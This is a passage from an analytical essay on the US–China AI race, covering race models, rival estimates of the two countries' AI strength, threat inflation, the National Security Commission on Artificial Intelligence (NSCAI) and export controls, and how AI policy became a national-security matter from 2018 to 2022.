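Armstrong's model also leaves out any agreement to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues had already noted that secrecy can hinder trust.

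### How well the model fits 2017–2022

The assumption of a single winner fits these years badly. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *AGI*, listed several simultaneous competitions, including for researchers, emerging markets and military uses. Knowledge also spread quickly. Arbel and Tokson recount that Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017 and that OpenAI used it to overtake Google. The assumption makes more sense for an AI that could rapidly improve itself and outpace every rival. Armstrong and colleagues had something close to this in mind, but few people in Washington were discussing it in 2017.

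The two countries weren't single teams either. Nextgov's *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* (2019) pointed out that Baidu belonged to the Partnership on AI, the mostly American industry group, and that Chinese and American researchers wrote papers together. Companies also made most of the decisions about safety. In the formula, Δ is the gap between the top two teams, wherever they are. If those are Google and OpenAI, a bigger lead over China doesn't give either of them more room for caution.

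The model assumes that safety only holds a developer back, which is true of some precautions but not others. An army needs drones that won't attack its own side, and Scharre argued that better testing would make military AI more effective as well as safer. A company selling software to hospitals has similar reasons to make it reliable. But a developer gains little from precautions against a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people, and the model is about these precautions.

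The critics' case in these years was therefore mostly a prediction. Besides the Osprey, Scharre pointed to accidents with self-driving cars and airline autopilots, which companies may have rushed to market to beat their competitors. These examples give reason to expect trouble from an AI race between states, but they don't show that the US–China rivalry had already made any AI system less safe.

### Can a lead buy safety?

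People who wanted the United States to stay far ahead could use the same formula. At an enmity of 0.6, doubling the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the leader's safety from 0.5 to 1, which eliminates the risk of disaster. A leader can stop and test only if its rival is far enough behind. An essay in TIME describes a related worry that if a careful laboratory pauses, the future may belong to a more reckless one, perhaps in China. The essay then disputes the comparison with an arms race.

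This is a serious argument, and it later provided a reason to restrict chip exports. But how a country gets its lead matters. Suppose it holds its rival back, which widens the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raises enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader's safety then falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

The lead also has to last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a lead as time to respond, because a follower must first close the gap. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. Benchmark scores can exaggerate this narrowing because they bunch together as models approach full marks. Leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, but Arbel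 and Tokson argue that those leads depend on factories and manufacturing know-how, which are much harder to copy than an algorithm.

Somebody must then use the lead to improve safety. In the model, the leader does so automatically because it loses nothing by being more careful. A real company may prefer to use the time to launch more products, so a government that wants more testing will probably have to require it. Meanwhile, American technology companies were citing China as a reason for lighter regulation.

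A lead is safe only if the rival also accepts second place. In Armstrong's model, a trailing team never gets to build its AI, so its recklessness can't hurt anyone. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets the trailing state deploy a risky technology early. If that state is far behind or only moderately hostile, it waits. If it is very hostile and fairly capable, it cuts corners, and the shared risk falls when it catches up. In a behavioural experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were also more inclined to choose unsafe development. People's behaviour in a game is only a rough guide to how governments act, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a moderate lead over a hostile rival is safe.

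Finally, the leader has to know that it is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Albert Einstein, who had written to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, later said he would have done nothing to support it had he known Germany would fail to build one. Overestimating China could lead to a similar mistake. At an enmity of 0.6, a leader that is 0.6 ahead can choose complete safety, but if it believes its lead is only 0.3, it will choose half that level.

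## How strong was China? Rival measurements, 2017–2022

The size of America's lead over China matters if misjudging it can lead a country to take needless risks. Between 2018 and 2021, analysts' estimates ranged from a US score twice as high as China's to no US lead at all. The think tank MacroPolo complained in *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) that the debate was "long on bombast and short on data". More data didn't settle the question, because the answer depended on what analysts counted.

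### Two scorecards

Jeffrey Ding made one of the first serious attempts in 2018, in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China’s AI Dream*. Ding took four drivers of progress in AI and estimated each country's share of the world total:

| Driver | What Ding counted | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8% | 46.2% |
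| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8% | 37.3% |
| Companies | Number of AI companies; investment in them; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9% | 41.1% |
| AI Potential Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

China led only in data. It was 14.5 points ahead there and 76.1 points behind on the other three drivers combined, so data would have to count about five times as much as each of the others for the two countries to tie. Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer, argued that China's lead in data would outweigh everything else.

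Ding called the index a rough guess. The number of phone users is a poor stand-in for data, since American companies also collect data from users abroad. Ding estimated investment in Chinese AI companies at $2.6 billion between 2012 and 2016, while a report from Tencent's research institute put it at $9.6 billion over an unclear period. But using the Tencent figure only raises China's score from 17 to about 19.

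The Center for Data Innovation's *Who Is Winning the AI Race* (2019) used many more indicators and added the European Union. Each indicator was worth a few points, which the three economies split in proportion to their totals. For example, China had 219 of the supercomputers counted, the United States 116 and the EU 92, so China received about half of the two points available for that indicator. Overall, the United States scored 44.2 out of 100, China 32.3 and the EU 23.5. China led in data and AI adoption, and the United States led in talent, research, company development and hardware.

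The centre also calculated the scores per worker, with the United States scoring 58.2 and China dropping to third at 17.5. Per-worker figures are useful for judging how much AI might raise living standards, but totals matter more for military power, because an army can draw on the whole country's engineers.

The scorecard left out government research funding because countries define AI research differently and some don't report what they spend on it. This is a big gap in a comparison with China, though it's hard to say which way including the funding would have moved the scores.

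### One database, two winners

Counts of research papers are particularly easy to turn upside down. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), from Stanford University, gave these shares of the world total for 2020, all from one database:

| What is counted | China | US |
|---|---|---|
| Journal papers | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| Citations of journal papers | 20.7% | 19.8% |
| Conference papers | 15.2% | 19.4% |
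| Citations of conference papers | 11.8% | 40.1% |

Which country's research was more influential depended on the type of publication. China had just overtaken the United States in the influence as well as the volume of its journal articles, but American conference papers attracted more than three times as many citations as Chinese ones, although the conference data for 2020 were still incomplete. The conference figures are probably a better measure of the frontier, because AI researchers usually present their best work at conferences. Michael Sellitto, who sat on the index's steering committee, told Stanford HAI's *AI Report* (2021) that the research picture was "not entirely clear".

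The Center for Data Innovation's figures show a similar reversal. In 2017 China published 15,199 AI papers, nearly 50 percent more than the United States' 10,287. But in 2016, the latest year with citation data, Chinese papers received 0.94 times the world average number of citations and American papers 1.83 times. Multiplying the paper counts by these rates gives about 14,300 for China and 18,800 for the United States, an American lead of almost a third. China's citation rate was rising quickly, though, from 0.59 in 2009.

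### Where researchers trained and where they worked

The number of AI researchers depends on the definition. Tencent, whose figures Ding used, counted employees of AI companies and found half as many in China as in the United States. The Center for Data Innovation counted people who had published a paper or held a patent and found nearly two-thirds as many in China. Among the top tenth of researchers worldwide by productivity and citations, China had 977 and the United States had 5,158.

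In *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, a highly selective AI conference. It took them to represent roughly the top fifth of the field. Nearly a third had earned their first degree in China, more than in any other country. Yet Chinese institutions employed only 10.6 per cent of these researchers, while American ones employed nearly 60 per cent. Most of the Chinese graduates had moved to the United States, and 88 per cent of those who finished graduate school there had stayed.

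China ranked first by where top researchers came from, but a distant second by where they worked. Workplace is the better measure of current strength, since a researcher at Google contributes to Google's models wherever she went to university. Origin is more useful for judging what might happen if researchers stopped moving between countries. MacroPolo estimated that if every top researcher of Chinese origin had to return to China, the American lead over China in top researchers would shrink by two-thirds.

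A sample from a single conference leaves out engineers who build products and anyone whose employer keeps their work secret, and it gives only a snapshot. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that the share of top researchers with a first degree from China had risen to 47 per cent by 2022. MIT Technology Review (2024) reported that 28 per cent of top researchers worked in China by then. The United States was still the top destination.

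### The case that China had caught up

Allison, Klyman and colleagues (2021) reached a much more alarming conclusion in *The Great Tech Rivalry*, a Harvard report. They looked at products, company valuations, research, patents and competitions, and wrote that China was already first in many AI races. They also adopted Eric Schmidt's description of China as a "full-spectrum peer competitor".

Some of this evidence was good. Chinese firms such as SenseTime and Megvii had a strong position in facial recognition, and Chinese teams regularly took the top places in a Stanford test of machine reading. Much of the rest measured something other than AI:

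- WeChat Pay had 900 million users in China, against 44 million for Apple Pay in the United States. But China has about four times as many people, and most Americans were happy with their credit cards.
- China had won 88 gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics and the United States 55. This is a programming contest for secondary-school students.
- China had six times as many patent publications in deep learning. The Center for Data Innovation had warned two years earlier that patent counts from China were hard to compare, because applicants filed only 4 per cent of AI patents from China in another country as well, compared with 32 per cent of those from the United States.

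The report also contained mistakes. It stated that Chinese start-ups received five of every ten venture-capital dollars invested in AI in 2018, and that American start-ups received four. Its source was a February 2018 article about 2017. For 2018, the Center for Data Innovation estimated that American start-ups received $10.7 billion and Chinese start-ups $5.4 billion. The report also cited the AI Index for the claim that China had overtaken the United States in "overall AI citations", but the AI Index had found this only for journal citations.

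The AI chapter's omissions mattered even more. Hardware was America's biggest advantage in Ding's index, but Allison and colleagues put semiconductors in a separate chapter, where they judged America still dominant. They conceded in a footnote that American researchers won far more best-paper awards.

The report was also not independent of Schmidt. He was the first key source listed for the AI chapter, one of six outside reviewers and the authority for its main finding. Allison had already worked with a technology leader on *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, an essay in The National Interest. Its stated purpose was to "sound an alarm", and a 2020 version named Schmidt as co-author. None of this was hidden, but a reader who saw that Schmidt and a Harvard report agreed might easily have mistaken one opinion for two independent ones.

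The chapter ended more cautiously than it began. Allison and colleagues thought China would have the advantage if the next decade was mainly about applying AI, and the United States would have it if the decade brought breakthroughs in algorithms and hardware.

### A fair test for threat inflation

Threat inflation is a claim about a rival's strength or intent that goes beyond what the evidence available at the time supported. Testing a claim means establishing what the speaker said and when, then checking whether the evidence at that date supported both the claim and the confidence behind it. Later events don't affect the result, so a weather forecaster who promises rain on a 30 per cent chance has exaggerated even if it rains.

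Officials may also have secret evidence, in which case outsiders can't apply the test properly. Neither speaker in the two cases below publicly pointed to any such evidence.

In November 2017, Schmidt forecast that China would catch up with the United States by 2020 and be better by 2025. Ding's index appeared a few months later but mostly used data from 2015 to 2017, so it's a fair guide to what an informed person could have known at the time. It put China at about half the American level, and Ding thought that catching up in hardware might take a long time, "if it happens at all".

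The trend was more favourable to Schmidt. At a leading AI conference, the American share of presentations fell from 55.2 per cent in 2010 to 48.4 per cent in 2015, while China's rose from 12.1 to 20.5 per cent. If the gap had kept shrinking at that rate, the two countries would have drawn level in about 2024. This is a crude calculation from one conference, but it suggests that it was reasonable to forecast parity in research by 2025. It was not reasonable to forecast parity by 2020, or to present the forecast as certain by using the word "will". Schmidt therefore exaggerated the threat moderately, and less so if, according to one account of the talk, he was only reporting the Chinese government's own goals. In February 2020 he made a more careful claim with a later date, writing that the United States would face a China with better research in the 2030s unless trends changed.

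Nicolas Chaillan had just resigned as the first chief software officer of the US Air Force, in protest at the slow pace of change. In October 2021 he told the Financial Times that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that it was "already a done deal". DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021) was typical of the headlines that followed.

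This claim fails the test badly. That January, ITIF's *Who Is Winning the AI Race* (2021), an update of the 2019 scorecard, had found that the United States still had a "substantial overall lead", though it was shrinking in some areas. Private investment in American AI companies in 2020 was more than twice that in Chinese ones. According to Insurance Journal (2021), Western intelligence assessments predicted that China would dominate many emerging technologies within about a decade. That forecast is alarming, but it doesn't measure China's strength at the time.

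Chaillan soon wrote, "I never said we lost," in a post quoted in Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer* (2021). He had meant that America would have no chance in 15 years unless it woke up. That was much closer to the official AI commission's warning that China could take the lead within a decade if trends continued. But Chaillan still insisted that China was already leading in AI, which the broad comparisons didn't support. He also acknowledged to Fox News, in *Former Pentagon official 'not surprised' by Chinese launch*, that American companies' AI was at the forefront.

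Chaillan knew a great deal about the Pentagon's bureaucracy, and his complaints about it may well have been right, but they weren't evidence about China. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* examined 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 by officers, defence engineers and academics, many of whom feared that their military was behind the American one in AI.

Breaking Defense's *‘Absolutely Not True’* (2021) reported that the Army's chief information officer, Raj Iyer, called Chaillan's claim "absolutely not true" and insisted that the United States had the best AI technology. Iyer, who was defending his own employer, pointed to American allies and close ties with industry but gave no measurements either.

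### Should a careful state assume the worst?

One could reply that governments shouldn't wait for balanced evidence. New weapons and chip factories take years to build, so a country that discovers too late that it has fallen behind may not recover, whereas one that overestimates its rival mostly wastes money. In *The Great Rivalry*, Allison (2021) argued that the findings didn't mean "game over" but should lead the United States to respond in proportion to the challenge.

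This is a good reason to prepare for a bad outcome that has, say, a one in five chance, but not to tell the public that the outcome is certain. A government that confuses the two can't respond proportionately, because it no longer knows how large the challenge is.

Overestimating a rival can also do more than waste money. It can press a government to skimp on safety, and a frightened government may choose measures that strengthen the rival. Based on MacroPolo's talent figures, if the United States expelled researchers of Chinese origin for fear of China's progress, it would lose 29 per cent of its top AI researchers, and China would more than double its own.

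### Inventing a technology or spreading it

Ding later argued that most of these comparisons measured the wrong thing. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he distinguished a country's ability to produce new advances from its ability to spread them through many kinds of productive work, which he called diffusion capacity. He thought diffusion deserved more attention for a general-purpose technology, one with many uses across the economy, because an advance that stays in a few laboratories adds little to national power, even if those laboratories are the best in the world.

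Allison and colleagues, like Kai-Fu Lee before them, also thought that applying AI would matter a great deal, but they expected this to favour China. Ding expected the opposite, citing China's limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills. In an interview with The Wire China, he argued that the United States was better at spreading key technologies.

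The two sides were partly looking at different users. China was ahead in consumer services such as mobile payments and in surveillance, where one large company or ministry can reach hundreds of millions of people. Ding focused more on whether ordinary factories, hospitals and offices could use AI, which requires many organizations to hire capable staff and change how they work. The Center for Data Innovation's finding that China led in adoption counts against this argument, but it dates from a time when most firms had barely started to use AI.

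If Ding is right, a short lead in inventing AI matters less than people who talk of an AI race assume. That weakens the case for Schmidt's alarm, but it also means the United States could fall behind even if its laboratories stayed ahead.

### The gap in late 2026

By 2026, people could compare the AI models themselves. That December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi, one of the strongest that anyone can download, had matched the level of a closed American model within 93 days. But on a separate index, Kimi still trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points.

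Other estimates from the same year varied a lot:

- In July, analysts quoted by Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, thought that an earlier Kimi model could narrow the gap within "weeks", without saying how small it would become.
- Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference in performance at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
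- Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the closed frontier on average since January.
- In November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can't train on private questions, even by accident, so the longer lag is probably more accurate for unfamiliar tasks. All these estimates exclude unreleased models.

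A gap of three to ten months best fits the early assessments that put China second and gaining, especially those from the Center for Data Innovation and ITIF. Ding's index also ranked the two countries correctly, though "half as strong" would misdescribe Chinese models in 2026. The index mostly measured resources, and Chinese companies have done more with less computing power than it would have suggested. Allison and colleagues' assessment of models looks more accurate than it did in 2021, although "peer" still overstates China's position. Schmidt expected China to be ahead by 2025, but in 2026 it was close and still behind. Chaillan's forecast runs to between 2036 and 2041, but the contest he called "already over" was still going on in 2026.

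## How AI policy moved into national-security institutions, 2018–2021

Eric Schmidt's forecasts about China carried more weight after 2018 because he was soon making them as chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in August of that year to work out how AI could serve national security. In 2016, the White House's science and economic advisers had written the main US documents on AI. By 2021, the most influential one came from the NSCAI, and people close to the commission were taking senior posts in the White House.

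The Pentagon had moved slightly earlier. In June 2018 the deputy secretary of defense, Patrick Shanahan, set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread AI through the armed forces, which had mostly run scattered projects. Its first projects were fairly mundane, such as predicting when helicopter parts would fail and mapping wildfires from the air. Also in June, after protests by employees, Google said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. This gave the Pentagon a new reason to worry that the best engineers wouldn't work for it.

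### Fifteen commissioners

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence act for fiscal year 2019, which also overhauled export-control law and widened the government's power to screen foreign investments. It told the commission to consider how to advance AI "to comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States". Ethics was among the nine subjects the commission had to review, but the mandate was based on the assumption that the country needed more AI.

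Leaders of six congressional committees appointed most of the commission's 15 members, and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the rest. Bob Work, the former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the members included the chief executives of Oracle and Amazon's cloud business, a research director from Microsoft and the head of AI at Google's cloud business. All four companies sold cloud computing, which AI uses heavily, and three of them were fighting over a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Others came from venture capital, research institutes and the intelligence world. Only Mignon Clyburn, a former communications regulator, was known mainly for overseeing an industry.

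Schmidt and organizations linked to him invested in AI companies more than 50 times during his chairmanship, according to a CNBC report relayed by Slashdot. He filed a 38-page financial disclosure, which the government withheld in full, according to EPIC. Quartz reported that his foundation also put $17 million into a fund that channeled money to a Chinese private-equity group with AI companies in its portfolio. More federal spending on AI would probably have helped the American investments, while a harder line on China could have hurt the Chinese one. A commission without industry members would have known much less about AI, but this one had few members with a professional reason to ask whether the spending was necessary.

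NSCAI worked almost entirely in private for its first year or so, holding dozens of closed meetings and receiving more than 100 briefings. EPIC sued in September 2019. The government argued that the commission did not have to release its records because it was not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. After losing that argument, the government said that a body covered by that act could not also fall under the law that requires advisory committees to meet in public. Judge Trevor McFadden of the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this too in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He ruled that the commission was subject to both laws, so it had to disclose past records and announce future meetings.

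The commission then opened its meetings and released thousands of pages. In one internal report, staff called the consequences of China's use of AI "draconian" but also described mass surveillance as "a killer application" for the technology. The public gained access only nine months before the final report. In 2016, the White House had held five public workshops before it began writing.

### What the commission asked for, and what it got

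NSCAI approved its final report, about 750 pages long, on 1 March 2021. Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, and said the United States "must win" the AI competition. They also wrote a single sentence in favor of working with partners on projects that benefit everyone, such as discovering vaccines.

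The letter asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research but did not make clear whether this was a yearly sum. Peterson (2021), in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*, took it to be annual. That is probably right, because the commission wanted $32 billion a year for civilian AI research by 2026 and $8 billion a year for the Pentagon's by 2025, which add up to $40 billion.

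Most of this money never came. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* puts civilian spending at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, when the commission's schedule called for $16 billion. The main proposals fared as follows:

| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for civilian AI research by 2026 | About $3.3 billion in 2025 |
| $8 billion a year for Pentagon AI research by 2025 | The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI for 2024 |
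| Perhaps $35 billion to revive American chip-making | Congress provided $39 billion for chip factories in 2022 |
| A National Technology Foundation, with $20 billion a year by 2026 | Not created; the National Science Foundation opened a smaller technology directorate |
| A White House Technology Competitiveness Council | Not created under Biden |
| A Digital Service Academy to train government technologists | Not created under Biden |

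The chip subsidy is the one big success, and NSCAI deserves only part of the credit. Schmidt and Work argued that nearly all the most advanced chips came from a single plant in Taiwan, 110 miles across the water from China. But as Peterson noted, Congress had authorized support for chip-making before the report came out, and Biden had ordered a review of supply chains. A chip shortage was also holding up car production, which voters could see.

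Congress was much more receptive to cheap organizational changes. Representatives Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik had championed NSCAI, and Stefanik said that many of the commission's early recommendations went into the 2021 defence act, MeriTalk reported. The act gave the Joint AI Center the power to buy its own technology, according to Crowell's *Advancing America’s Dominance in AI* (2021). It also required the National Science Foundation to set up a task force on a shared computing resource for researchers, an idea NSCAI had promoted. Later in 2021, a House committee adopted 11 more amendments based on the commission's advice, according to Vote Smart.

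### Machines rather than chips

NSCAI's advice on export controls was narrower than the policy that followed in 2022. The commission wanted to focus on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet light. An older type, the argon fluoride immersion machine, can still produce fairly advanced chips. Van Gerven reported that the Dutch government, under American pressure, had let ASML's licence to ship extreme ultraviolet machines to China lapse in 2019. China could still buy the older type.

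NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan normally refuse licences for both types of equipment, to stay two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. The commission also acknowledged in *Technology Protection* that it wanted export controls to slow rivals' own industries as well as keep sensitive equipment from them. This departed from the older policy of refusing only sales that would directly help the Chinese military.

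But the commission warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips would substantially damage American chip makers and could make the country less competitive overall. For high-end AI chips, it proposed only that American sellers certify that the chips would not be used for human-rights abuses and report their sales to China every quarter. In October 2022 the Biden administration went well beyond this by restricting the chips themselves. Policy on lithography machines, however, fell short of the commission's advice. In June 2026 the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* reported that Chinese chip makers were still acquiring immersion machines.

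Meanwhile, the Commerce Department showed little sign of urgency. The 2018 law had ordered it to identify emerging and foundational technologies that needed export controls. By March 2021 it had not named any under that provision, and its panel of outside experts had not met for almost two years.

### Talks about nuclear weapons

News coverage of the report focused on weapons. The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, and Noel Sharkey, who campaigns against them, called the report "shocking and frightening" in the BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*. In the same chapter, the commission proposed a programme of talks with China and Russia. This received less attention, although The Cipher Brief called part of it one of the commission's most dramatic recommendations.

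In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, NSCAI recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same. It also wanted to discuss AI in the existing US–Russian security dialogue and to start an equivalent one with China. China had resisted such a dialogue for almost a decade. But Chinese experts had recently joined several unofficial meetings on the safety of military AI, which the commission saw as a possible sign of interest in official talks. It hoped these might lead to a standing dialogue on practical ways to build confidence.

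The commission acknowledged that nobody could verify a nuclear pledge of this sort, but thought it could still help, because a country that believes its rivals keep humans in charge has less reason to automate its own launch decisions. Yet it dismissed a treaty on autonomous weapons partly because Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", a phrase quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. These two positions are hard to reconcile fully. One could defend the difference by arguing that no government wants a computer to start a nuclear war by mistake, whereas an army might gain a lot by secretly breaking a ban on autonomous drones. But that argument rests on incentives, so it implies that China can be a reliable partner where its interests coincide with America's.

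The United States wrote human control over nuclear decisions into its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the principle in November 2024.

### From Georgetown to the White House

NSCAI may have influenced policy more through its people, chiefly the commissioner Jason Matheny, than through its recommendations. Matheny had researched existential risk at Oxford, run the intelligence agencies' research office and founded CSET, the Georgetown centre that counted articles about the AI race. In March 2021, a week after NSCAI's final report, he took three White House titles, according to Nextgov's *Biden’s Latest Tech Appointments* (2021). He coordinated technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC) and was deputy director for national security at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had helped run the 2016 workshops on AI.

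Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow at CSET, had already become the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. Saif Khan, who had studied the chip industry at CSET, joined the NSC that April. Matheny also recruited Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity. According to a WIRED investigation cited by Transformer, this group did key work on the 2022 export controls.

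Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that some people consider this arrangement a conflict of interest. CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic, which later lobbied to keep the chip controls. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

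The appointments show that by 2021 expertise in AI policy had become a qualification for a national-security job. Simple capture by AI companies or donors is an unlikely explanation for them. Anthropic was a new company in early 2021 and had not released a product. Donors tend to fund people who already agree with them, and an administration that wants to be tough on Chinese technology will hire people who have studied how. The officials also departed from NSCAI's advice when they restricted AI chips, because the commission had advised against broad controls.

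The commission closed in October 2021. Schmidt, Work and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, then used money from a Schmidt fund to found the Special Competitive Studies Project and continue the commission's work privately.

### How China made AI a security matter

In China, AI was arguably a security matter from the start. In April 2014 Xi Jinping announced the "overall national security outlook", a doctrine that extended national security to eleven areas, including culture, ecology, information, and science and technology. Its foundation was political security, which in practice means the Communist Party's hold on power. When the State Council published its AI plan in 2017, it could present AI as a security priority without departing from existing policy.

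Jinghan Zeng, a political scientist then at Lancaster University, argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that Chinese leaders securitized AI to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. Beijing sets national goals but relies on provinces and firms with their own priorities, and it signals that a goal comes first by calling it a matter of national security. Chinese audiences were receptive to this message because they learn at school that technological backwardness left the country open to foreign invasion in the nineteenth century. Zeng also warned that an inward-looking, nationalist approach could harm China's AI ambitions.

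This is a plausible account of the rhetoric, but it is hard to tell how much the rhetoric achieved. Local officials already had strong reasons to promote AI, because it promised investment and growth, and their careers partly depended on both. Technology companies had been investing heavily in AI before the plan. In late 2017 the science ministry chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to lead national AI platforms, and these companies probably cared at least as much about state support as about national survival.

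In the United States, technology executives and advisers spent much of their effort persuading the government, while in China, if Zeng is right, the government was persuading the companies.

### Was AI securitized?

NSCAI said that AI in the hands of rivals, above all China, endangered American security, prosperity and democratic values. Congress and the president, the audience that mattered, accepted this claim in part. They created offices and hired the people who had made the claim, but declined to pay for most of what those people said was necessary. They provided only a fifth of the recommended civilian research money, and would probably have provided more if they had believed the country's survival was at stake.

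Measures that normal politics would not have allowed are harder to find. The commission's secrecy comes closest, and a court ended it. Most of the other measures went through Congress in the ordinary way. The civilian National AI Initiative, which the National Science Foundation leads, became law inside a defence act, but this need not mean that security was taking over. Defence acts have to pass every year, so members of Congress attach unrelated measures to them, as RTInsights' *Many Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Included in the NDAA* (2021) explains.

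The years 2018 to 2021 therefore fit the routine version of securitization better than the dramatic one. Security officials acquired authority over AI through appointments, mandates and budget lines, and only later used that authority for measures as drastic as the chip controls. It barely makes sense to ask whether China's measures were exceptional, because nearly everything was already a security matter under the overall national security outlook.

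American policy still addressed ethics during this shift. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Defense Innovation Board, which Schmidt also chaired, had drafted them. NSCAI recommended risk assessments for government AI, an independent auditor and more oversight of privacy. These were substantial proposals, but EPIC complained that the commission had not asked Congress for any binding limits on the use of AI. The Pentagon's principles applied only to the Pentagon, which judged its own compliance.

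Most civilian AI also remained free of AI-specific rules. Officials mostly worried about falling behind China rather than about AI itself, so regulating American companies could look like a threat too. In November 2020 the White House told agencies to avoid rules that would needlessly hold back AI.

Few researchers have tried to measure securitization in official texts. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared policy documents from the United States, the European Union and China, including the EU's AI Act and Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. They slid a window 15 words long across each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together more often than chance would predict. On their scale, 0 means no more than chance and 1 means always together. The closest companions of the word "safety" were:

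| Texts | Closest term | Next closest |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Health (0.52) | Security (0.32) |
| US | Robustness (0.38) | Reliability (0.34) |
| China | Stability (0.24) | Evaluation or testing (0.23) |

Guo and Zhang concluded that the EU, the United States and China use the same words for different things. The EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure to keep stable. They argued that these differences make international coordination very difficult even when everyone sincerely wants it.

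The US result is weakly supported, because "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in just 15 windows of the US texts, about as many as a single use of the word would produce. The EU result is much better supported, with "health" appearing in 975 windows. All the documents date from 2023 to 2025, so they can't be used to trace how the language changed between 2018 and 2021.

Language also partly explains the Chinese result, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean preventing accidents, protecting the state, or controlling what chatbots say about politics. An agreement is still possible, but American negotiators who propose talks on "AI safety" would need to specify which of these they mean.

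## The China Initiative and the strain on joint research, 2018–2022

In November 2018, three months after Congress created the NSCAI, the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese theft of technology that soon reached university laboratories. Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced it during the trade war and spoke of "deliberate, systematic, and calculated threats", according to USC's *Looking at the U.S. Justice Department's China Initiative* (2021). The campaign covered every field of science, and its best-known defendants did not work on AI, but it matters for AI because US and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes.

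### Spies and paperwork

The Department of Justice set the programme ten goals. The first was to pursue trade secret theft, and others dealt with foreign investment, supply chains and unregistered agents of China. Another called for a strategy against "non-traditional collectors", such as university researchers whom China had co-opted into passing on technology.

Prosecutors brought some charges under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which makes it a crime to steal trade secrets, with heavier penalties if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. They brought others under general laws against false statements, wire fraud and tax offences. A scientist who left a Chinese post off a grant application could be charged under these general laws without having stolen or leaked anything.

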